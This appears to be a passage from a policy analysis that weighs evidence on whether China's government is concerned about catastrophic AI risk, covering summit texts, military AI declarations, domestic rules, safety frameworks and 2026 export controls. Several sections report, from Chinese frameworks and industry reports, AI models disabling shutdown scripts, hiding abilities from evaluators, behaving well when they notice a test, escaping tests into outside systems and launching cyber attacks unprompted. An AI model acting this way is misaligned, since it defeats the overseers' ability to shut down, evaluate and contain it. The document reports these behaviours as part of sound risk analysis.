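The next day's agreement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), names ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU. Of the countries listed at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing, while India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia are still included. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. The ministers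 agreed to work out thresholds for "severe risk", which included models that could evade human oversight. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that the signatories also planned safety tests that would work across borders.

China signed again in Paris in February 2025, along with about 60 other countries. By then the organisers had shifted the subject from safety to inclusion and sustainability, and the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civilian uses. A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, including China and the United States, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports.

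The United States signed the New Delhi text even though its president calls warnings of AI catastrophe a "hoax", so an unconcerned Chinese government would have signed too. China's signature there therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. So does its signature in Paris, where the text contained no commitments on dangerous models. The ratio for Bletchley is slightly higher, perhaps 1.2, because the whole summit was about catastrophic risk and China could have declined to attend. That figure would be right if 90% of concerned governments and 75% of unconcerned ones would have signed, the latter mainly to have a say in international discussions of AI.

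### The military texts

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the *Call to Action* from REAIM (2023) mostly invited governments to study the subject and exchange lessons. It also notes that adopting AI too slowly "may result in a military disadvantage". China signed and recommended that states work through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. A later Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrongly implies that China stayed out in 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia among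 the 57 states that agreed.

The United States presented its own Political Declaration on military AI on the same occasion. Governments that endorse it accept that people in a responsible chain of command should be accountable for the use of AI, and that states should reduce bias and accidents (text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). Forty-five countries had joined by November 2023, but China had not (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*).

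REAIM's second text, the *Blueprint for Action* of September 2024, was more specific. REAIM (2024) adopted the broad British and French wording on human control of nuclear weapons, called for measures to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors", and acknowledged the American declaration. Sixty-one states supported the Blueprint, according to South Korea's Foreign Ministry (2024). China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. Fox News' *China opts out of international blueprint* (2024) reports that the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about the summit, pointed to Xi's own governance initiative and did not explain the refusal.

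The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, dropped the nuclear clause. The *Pathways to Action* from REAIM (2026) recommends legal reviews, audit trails, incident reporting and, where countries are willing, visits to one another's facilities. It lists loss of control among the risks and warns that AI may advance, possibly as far as "Artificial Superintelligence", faster than the methods for checking it. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present signed at first. The list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) later reached 45 but did not include China or the United States.

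| Text | What it asked of governments | Catastrophic risk | China | United States | China's reason for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Identify shared risks, build own policies | Named | Accepted | Accepted | – |
| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | Support safety institutes, share research | Safety in general | Stayed out | Accepted | None reported |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Define severe-risk thresholds, develop compatible tests | Named | Stayed out | Accepted | None reported |
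| Paris, February 2025 | Support inclusive, sustainable AI | Not a focus | Accepted | Refused | – |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing concrete | Security in general | Accepted | Accepted | – |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Study military AI, exchange lessons | Only escalation | Accepted | Accepted | – |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Responsible command, fewer accidents | Only accidents | Stayed out | Wrote it | None reported |
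| REAIM Seoul, September 2024 | Human control of nuclear use, limits on who obtains military AI | Partly: weapons of mass destruction | Refused | Accepted | None; pointed to Xi's initiative |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Reviews, audits, voluntary exchanges | Partly: loss of control | Refused | Refused | No official reason |

### Explaining the refusals

China may not want to be bound, even by the loose commitments that specific recommendations create. It may object to texts that the United States or its allies sponsor. Or it may want the UN, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and the support of many developing countries, to write the rules. Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily, gave versions of the first two reasons when he explained China's refusal at A Coruña, according to Geopolitechs. China's delegate there, Li Chijiang, asked for the UN to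 play "its due role".

Most of China's refusals fit all three explanations. Its acceptances and its positions on two UN resolutions of December 2025 do more to distinguish them. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored the general resolution on military AI (RSIS, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, 2026). The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Text | If China avoids specific demands | If it objects to American and allied sponsors | If it insists on the UN | What China did |
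|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accepted |
| Bletchley | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accepted |
| Political Declaration | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse | Stayed out |
| Paris | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accepted |
| UN resolution on military AI | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on nuclear command | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Abstained |

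The explanation that China avoids specific demands fits every case where it makes a clear prediction. The official should not give this much weight, because none of these texts is binding and it is easy to decide afterwards that the texts China refused were the demanding ones. The other two explanations clearly fail as general rules, because China signed texts in three countries allied with the United States and declined to support a UN resolution that Mexico proposed.

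Authorship and venue may still explain particular cases. China accepted the Bletchley text, which mentions catastrophe, in the same month that it stayed out of the milder American declaration. American authorship is the most obvious reason. A preference for the UN may also matter more as a text becomes more demanding, because China can sign general principles anywhere but may want detailed rules to come from a body where it has more influence. The UN resolution on military AI cannot be used to test this idea, because it only invited governments to three days of informal talks in Geneva.

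The *Blueprint* is harder to interpret because it contains several clauses that China might dislike. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy, suggests that Beijing feared pressure to reveal how it commands its nuclear weapons. He also mentions the Western-led setting and Russia's opposition, and warns in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that it is hard to tell which mattered. The Biden–Xi statement two months later narrows the possibilities. In it, China agreed with the United States on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not accept the *Blueprint*'s wider language about "informing" that decision. The clause about "irresponsible actors" may also have reminded Chinese officials of American export controls.

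China also refused the A Coruña text, which has no nuclear clause. The nuclear explanation can still hold, because the governments there promised to build on the *Blueprint* and publicise its principles, so China could hardly have endorsed the A Coruña text without partly endorsing the *Blueprint*. The two refusals are therefore close to a single piece of evidence, and they mostly concern military secrecy. An official who has already lowered her estimate of Chinese concern because China abstained on nuclear command at the UN should barely lower it again.

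Among the texts China did not join, only the Seoul ministers' statement made specific demands about dangerous frontier models. It is the best evidence in the table against Chinese concern. Six months earlier, China had joined a meeting of ministers in the same process, most of them from the same countries. The biggest change between the two meetings was in what governments were asked to do. Once governments agree on a threshold for severe risk, others can ask whether a Chinese model has crossed it, and compatible tests would help them check.

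China's absence from the Seoul list has less damaging explanations. In May 2024 China had no national safety institute to take part in joint testing, and the association that now represents it abroad did not begin work until the following February, in Paris. Brazil also signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, and its absence is not generally taken as a sign of indifference. A concerned government might also have wanted to set its own thresholds before discussing them with a rival. If 40% of concerned governments and 50% of unconcerned ones would have stayed out, the likelihood ratio is 0.8. Combined with the ratio of 1.2 for Bletchley, this lowers a 30% estimate that the government is concerned only to about 29%.

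### British and American refusals

Britain's record suggests that a country can refuse to sign a summit declaration and still be concerned about AI risk. Britain refused to sign in Paris, where China signed, even though it had founded the summit series at Bletchley and joined the ministers' agreement on severe risk in Seoul. Its spokesperson complained that the Paris text offered too little that was practical on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. British priorities may have shifted because a different party had come to power since Bletchley, but the new government signed at both New Delhi and A Coruña.

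The United States refused the same text for nearly the opposite reason. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Trump administration has applied this view elsewhere. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, arguing that it could lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as the Arms Control Association reports. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, the United States was one of two countries that voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, according to AP (2026). The risks had not become smaller between 2024 and 2025, but a new president had taken office who distrusted international rules, whatever he thought of the risks.

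So a government may refuse to sign because it wants a stronger text or because it wants none. Jin's account of A Coruña includes both motives. He wrote that Beijing found the declaration too incomplete to be worth signing, which resembles the British complaint about Paris. He also wrote that China was catching up in military AI and needed to avoid "unreasonable rules". A government that finds a text too weak can propose a stronger one. Li told the delegates that weapon systems must "always remain under human control", which is stricter than the summit's call for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement. But the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions no rule or test that would put Li's phrase into practice, and Li said that China would continue to develop its own military AI.

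### China's own proposals

China has also written its own texts, in which it decides what to include and what to leave out. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He called for AI to stay under human control, for testing according to the level of risk, and for cooperation against misuse by terrorists, all of which are relevant to catastrophic risk. But he also opposed "exclusive groups" and technological barriers, by which he evidently meant American alliances and export controls. To follow the initiative in full, the United States would have had to abandon one of its main policies, while China would have had to do little that it was not already doing.

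In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented an AI action plan in Shanghai that covers computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries, as well as assessing risks and sharing information about threats. He also proposed a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate AI development and rules. He did not specify what a member government would have to do if one of its companies built a dangerous model.

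| Proposal | What it would oblige China to do | Relevance | Standing it would bring | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Nothing that outsiders could check | Human control and misuse, among other aims | A Chinese alternative to Western texts | 1.1 |
| Action plan, 2025 | Cooperate, without deadlines or thresholds | Risk assessment, among many development aims | Leadership among developing countries | 1.1 |
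| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 | Host and help to pay for it | Low unless it deals with dangerous models | A permanent institution on Chinese soil | 1.0 |

The standing is valuable even if no government adopts the proposals. Three days after the Paris summit, China Daily (2025) quoted analysts who thought the American refusal had made Xi's initiative more relevant. Mao had already used the initiative in 2024 to answer questions about the *Blueprint*. China has also sought an audience for its ideas. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference* (2024) records that in September 2024 China held a meeting with Zambia at the UN and announced a plan to help other countries build their AI capacity. An unconcerned government that wanted influence would have done all of this. The three proposals also repeat one another, so the official should count them as a single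 piece of evidence with a ratio of about 1.1.

Paying for the Shanghai organisation every year would show that China values it, since governments do not usually build institutions they intend to ignore. But China could value it for reasons other than concern about catastrophic risk, because the host of an international organisation can influence its agenda, its staff and the technical standards it promotes. The organisation's rules would be better evidence of that concern. If members had to report dangerous test results, Chinese companies would have to report theirs too, possibly to foreign governments that were deciding whether to buy their models.

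## Domestic AI rules that bind Chinese firms

Chinese law requires companies to get the regulator's approval before launching a public chatbot. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration and other summit texts, domestic rules make firms pay for tests, wait for permission and sometimes redesign their products. Complying is costly, but the rules are weak evidence that the government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk, because a government that wanted only to police speech, protect children and stop fraud would have written most of them anyway.

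The separating condition explains why such a heavy burden can reveal so little. Suppose the chatbot rules cost the state 20, mostly in slower growth of an industry it wants to promote, and make censorship easier by an amount worth 18. Being believed is worth 4, as in the earlier examples. An unconcerned government would gain 22, which is more than the cost, so it would adopt the rules, as would a concerned one. Suppose also that a compulsory test of whether models help people make a dangerous virus costs only 5 but has no side benefit. An unconcerned government would reject the test because it would gain only 4. A concerned government that values the reduction in risk at 5 would gain 9, so it would adopt the test. The test therefore separates the two types, even though it costs a quarter as much as the rules.

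### What the binding rules require

The most important rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in China. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. Much of the work is preparing the 2,000 or more test questions for the assessment. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (People's Daily, 2026) explains that the measures also require lawfully obtained data and respect for other people's rights. The measures forbid content that violates core socialist values.

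The scope of the measures suggests that the drafters had influence over public opinion in mind. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally does not have to file, because the public never reads its answers, even though such a model could still escape its operators' control or help an employee plan an attack. The duty to file also depends on a service's influence over opinion, whatever the model's capability, so a chatbot with modest capabilities and many users has to file, while a much more capable research model may not have to.

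Since September 2025, firms have also had to label AI-generated content with both a mark people can see or hear and hidden data in the file. Labels help against fraud, rumours and faked videos. They might slightly reduce large-scale disinformation, but they don't keep a model under control or stop it from explaining how to make a weapon.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. It supports basic research and calls for better ethics rules, more risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. Concordia AI judged in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the amendment is mainly a policy signal, because it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address risks such as AI-assisted cyber attacks.

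The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, are much more demanding. They cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and address serious harms to individual users, not harms to many people at once. Providers must build separate modes for different age groups, obtain parental consent for users under 14 and refuse to supply minors with virtual partners or family members. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

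One binding rule could apply to dangerous research before there is any product. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review the ethics of AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need review by outside experts. The final version dropped a phrase that had required committees only "where conditions permit", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A committee could in principle stop an experiment with a model that copies itself. But the committee belongs to the institution that wants to run the experiment, and when the measures appeared, two state institutes were still planning the standards for what reviewers should look for.

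None of these regulations requires a model to pass a test on biological misuse, cyber attacks or loss of control. Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that control of politically sensitive content had been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs had played a supplementary role. The companion rules have since added child protection.

The enforcement cases that People's Daily describes fit the same pattern. Police detained a man in Jiangsu who had used AI to invent a story about two officials being punished for misconduct. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison for building an app that produced obscene content. The internet regulator penalised accounts that imitated public figures to sell things. The newspaper selected these cases, so they don't show how common each kind of enforcement is, but a state also spends police and court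 time on the harms it cares about.

### What the rules cost, and whom

Firms rarely publish their compliance costs, but outsiders can sometimes see the delays that compliance causes. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Baidu needed some of those five months to improve the product anyway. It also lost fewer customers by waiting than it would have if OpenAI had offered ChatGPT in China.

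More recently, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China has written of Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases", which she explains as strategy. In her account, the race is a decade-long contest over whose AI the developing world will use and whose industries will make the best use of it. A government that sees the race this way loses little by holding a model back for a few months, so the delay gives the official weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it would if Beijing expected the race to end next year.

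The companion rules show more directly which burdens regulators will impose on firms, because the Cyberspace Administration published a draft in December 2025 and then revised it. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final text exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. It also requires only "necessary intervention measures" when a user is in danger, where the draft required a human to take over the conversation. AI Safety in China argues that the agencies removed requirements that firms would have struggled to meet at scale. However, the agencies strengthened the protections for children by adding the ban on virtual partners and a ban on content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour.

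So Chinese regulators listen to industry but will override it for a harm they take seriously. If they were similarly worried about biological misuse, the official would expect at least one clause on it to have become stricter for firms between draft and final text, but she can't find one in the binding rules so far.

### Texts that name the danger

The clearest official Chinese language on catastrophic AI risk appears in documents that firms don't have to follow. The standards body TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 2.0, published in 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. It also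 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer note that its proposed remedies include keeping sensitive weapons material out of training data and equipping systems with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats several of these dangers as already present. It says that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test into real outside systems. It also describes agents that start cyber attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 promises to study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risk.

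The same framework calls promoting innovation the first priority. It lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI, next to faulty chips and poisoned data. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, it also covers threats to ideological security and the loss of cultural diversity. An official who counts mentions of loss of control will therefore overestimate that risk's importance in the document, though it is no longer a minor topic.

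TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, but the timing is only weak evidence that Beijing wrote it for American readers. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 presented it at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, and version 2.0 came out during the same annual event in 2025. Sheehan and Singer take the choice of that domestic event as a sign that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though it comes with an English translation. A text that officials write chiefly for one another wins them less credit abroad and is slightly better evidence of what they think.

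The table lists the main documents that bear on frontier risks and their legal force.

| Document | What it contains on frontier risks | Does it bind firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Weapons knowledge, loss of control, circuit breakers | No |
| Emergency-response guidelines, September 2025 | Grades for AI incidents, nothing explicit on frontier risks | No |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | Deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields | No |
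| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | It instructs developers, but enforcement is unclear |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Self-improvement, autonomous cyber attacks, catastrophic risk | No |
| National standard on agent safety, in drafting | Not settled | Yes, once adopted |
| Economic planners' programme, November 2026 | Safety standards from development to use, disclosure of incidents | Not yet |

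The benchmark comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests models. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT had planned broad testing in 2024, but the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Version 2.0 adds a category for frontier safety. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. The benchmark shows that CAICT knows what it ought to measure, but it will be better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk once CAICT publishes a result that embarrasses a leading Chinese company.

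China has acted more firmly on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Early in 2026, an agent program called OpenClaw spread so quickly in China that the industry ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings about it. In May, three agencies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final decision. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Concordia AI's Brian Tse told Reuters would be the world's first.

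A mandatory standard has legal force, so it could turn the frameworks' language into requirements that firms must spend money to meet. Its value as evidence of concern will depend on what it requires. With OpenClaw, officials mostly feared leaked data, malicious plug-ins and instructions hidden on web pages, which any government would want to prevent. A 90-page TC260 report on agents also focuses on such near-term problems, although it proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. An unconcerned government would also adopt a standard that required only good cybersecurity, but one that made developers prove they can shut down an agent that resists could be moderate evidence of concern.

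The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced the broadest programme on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, said the commission was speeding up legislation to supervise AI models at every stage, from data and computing power to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The NDRC also wants transition periods, detailed guidance and trial zones in which firms can make mistakes.

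Bloomberg, cited in SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, interprets the announcement as an effort to balance growth against the danger that AI might run out of control or assist cyber attacks. That is a fair reading of part of it, but Wang also spent a good deal of the press conference on job losses, deepfakes, privacy, emotional dependence on chatbots and China's 56,000 smart factories, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警*. The disclosure proposal deserves the most attention, because a government that cared only about its image would not make firms publicly report that a model had escaped from a test.

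Taken together, these documents have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 as evidence that the Chinese government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. That would be right if 75% of concerned governments would have produced something similar by now, and 50% of unconcerned ones would have too because their experts read the same research as everyone else. This ratio would raise a 30% estimate that the government is concerned to about 39%. The binding rules on content, labels and AI companions have a ratio of about 1, so they would barely change the estimate.

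### How quickly a warning becomes a rule

A non-binding framework may still be the first step towards a binding rule. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety.

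The 2024 framework allows a rough comparison because it covers both the labelling of AI-generated content and loss of control, and work on the two has progressed very differently. TC260 published the framework in September 2024 and a plan for the standards to implement it four months later. Standards on labelling took effect within a year. More than two years after the framework was published, no binding rule specifies how developers should test for loss of control. The same officials used the same procedure for both, but they finished the rule that helps them police content and deferred the one on loss of control.

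The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in priorities. Labeling a picture is easy, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would escape control, and a careful regulator might not want to write an immature test into law. This explanation is weaker for biological misuse, since a regulator could at least require chatbots to refuse a list of dangerous requests.

The Cyberspace Administration has also had opportunities to write binding rules on catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that since its generative AI rules the agency had "not rushed to issue new hard laws" and was working through the frameworks instead. Its next major regulation, issued in April 2026, covered AI companions. On 26 November a different agency, the National Data Administration, published a draft that asks AI companies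 to control the risks of their models' outputs. According to IT之家, the risks named in the draft are illegal content, violations of privacy, trade secrets and copyright, and departures from mainstream values.

A general AI law could change this. A vice minister of justice called such legislation a priority in May 2026 (Global Times, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026), and the NDRC promised in July to speed it up (Tang, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, 2026). Some scholars who have written model laws want developers to guard against catastrophic loss of control. But articles in state media argued in April that it was too early for a unified law, and in October the State Council preferred to regulate industry by industry, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*.

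### Machinery built for censorship

An optimist can accept that China built its system to control information and still find it reassuring, because few governments could introduce a compulsory safety test for frontier models as easily. The government already has a register of algorithms, a compulsory assessment before launch, a network of testing institutes and the power to take a product off the market. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* traces these tools to earlier rules for social media, online games and e-commerce. Officials have adapted them several times and could do so again. Adding 200 questions about pathogens to the 2,000 that developers already have to prepare would make the test a tenth longer.

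The argument is sound, but it only shows what China can do. A government that censors its internet would have the same tools even if it were unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk, so having them isn't evidence of concern.

The rules also suit some dangers better than others. A model can learn to refuse a question about nerve gas in much the same way as it learns to refuse one about Tiananmen. Loss of control needs a different kind of test, in which evaluators give an agent tools and a task and watch what it does. Framework 3.0 warns that models may behave well in such tests because they notice they are being tested. AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that, in Concordia AI's evaluations of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That fits this difference, although it may have nothing to do with Chinese rules. The filing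 system also leaves out models that a company keeps for internal use. Independent monitors inside the companies could cover those models, but according to The Standard, China has not proposed any.

Where the existing assessment system can accommodate a new test, the official should expect both concerned and unconcerned governments to add it more often. Adding the test is then weaker evidence of concern, and not adding it is stronger evidence against concern. Suppose the official initially puts the chance that a government is concerned at 30%, and that without such a system, 40% of concerned governments and 5% of unconcerned ones would introduce a compulsory test for biological misuse. Seeing the test would raise the estimate to about 77%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 21%. If a working system made the test easy to add, those shares might be 80% and 40%. Seeing the test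 would then raise the estimate only to about 46%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 13%.

China's regulators also cannot easily claim to be unaware of the problem. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. The government has so far not required firms to strengthen those safeguards.

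An estimate of 13% would still be much too low for China at the end of 2026. The regulator may already ask about weapons in assessments that outsiders never see. The agent standard is on its way, and officials who think the danger is some years off may not have got to testing yet. Running a test is also easier than acting on a failure. If a leading Chinese model failed, the regulator would have to hold it back while American rivals kept selling theirs, so even a concerned government might hesitate to require the test. Given all this, perhaps 40% of concerned governments and 25% of unconcerned ones in China's position would have made such a test compulsory by now. The absence of a compulsory test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers an estimate of 30% to about 26%.

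## The October 2026 export controls on advanced AI

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the core technology of China's best AI models abroad. A spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce said that the controls would help keep AI under human control. Unlike the safety frameworks, the controls would bind firms, and they could hurt an industry that the leadership wants to grow. But governments also restrict exports to stop rivals from copying their technology or to gain bargaining power, and the same proposal covers solar cells, which pose no risk of escaping human control.

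### What Announcement 48 covers

The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly published the proposal as Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

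For large models, the licence requirement applies to the weights (the trained parameters), source code, architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient. It covers any model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the ranking can be for overall performance, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and that the ministry does not say whose rankings count.

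The limit on training compute would affect nobody yet. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs near 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes the proposed bans. One covers AI technology that meets certain thresholds, can generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Others cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and powerful agents used in sensitive settings such as government systems.

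The exemptions are broad. The ministry told reporters, in answers that IT之家 reproduced, that companies could still offer restricted models to foreigners through apps, websites and APIs. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) adds that future open-source releases can receive automatic licences.

The only requirement already in force is that exporters register before they sell a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal was under way when the rule took effect. Everything else is still a draft. The ministry accepted comments until 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided, and Herbert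 Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, calls the controls a proposal, though both may have been written before the comment period ended.

### What the controls would cost

Foreigners usually use a Chinese model by calling it over the internet or by downloading its weights, and the draft allows both. The draft mainly burdens companies that keep their weights secret and want to install a model on someone else's machines.

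Suppose a foreign bank will not send customer data to a Chinese server and asks Baidu to install Ernie 5.0 in the bank's own data centre. The magazine South Reviews (2026) points out in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that Ernie 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and closed weights, so the exemption for public technology would not help. Baidu would need a licence, which officials could delay or refuse. If Baidu instead ran the model for the bank in its own overseas data centre, the licence could be automatic.

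The controls will cover more models as companies build larger ones. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Founders and investors would also lose some freedom to sell a company to a foreign buyer. These burdens are real, but companies would bear most of them, and the state would lose much less than it would by restricting downloads of Chinese models.

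### The stricter limits that officials discussed

Officials did consider restricting downloads. Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other firms in the month before 8 July 2026. The participants discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

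One reason for the meetings was fear of an American model, Anthropic's Mythos. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities worried that it could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. This is a fear of AI-assisted cyber attacks by a rival government. Controls on Chinese exports would do nothing to stop Mythos, though they might keep comparable Chinese tools out of American hands.

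Chinese legal experts had proposed a more targeted system in May, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their discussion. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and developers could release the most sensitive frontier models only within China or not at all. The proposal would have put safety ahead of foreign adoption where the two conflicted, which Xi avoided doing when he endorsed open source that summer.

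The October draft did not follow it. A company that publishes the weights of a restricted model would need a licence, but the ministry says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. The draft may encourage risky releases in the short term. ChinaTalk observes that companies have an incentive to release their largest models before the catalogue becomes final, because it will exempt models that are already public.

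An automatic licence would still give the ministry advance notice of each release. If officials became more worried, they could replace it with a proper review without first having to establish that publishing weights counts as an export. The draft gives Beijing a way to restrict open models later, which would appeal both to a government concerned about catastrophic risk and to one that expected to need leverage.

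### Four explanations for the draft

The table shows how well each of four motives predicts the main clauses. The motives are not mutually exclusive, and Chinese leaders may see little difference between some of them. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

| Clause | Preventing misuse | Protecting know-how | Bargaining with Washington | Keeping firms under Chinese jurisdiction |
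|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting AI attack tools | Yes | Weakly | No | No |
| Licences for the core technology of top models | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Licences for chip, memory and cluster technology | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registration when control passes to a foreign owner | No | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Exemption for online access | Yes | Yes | No | Neutral |
| Near-automatic licences for new open models | No | Weakly | No | Neutral |
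| Controls on solar technology | No | Yes | Yes | No |

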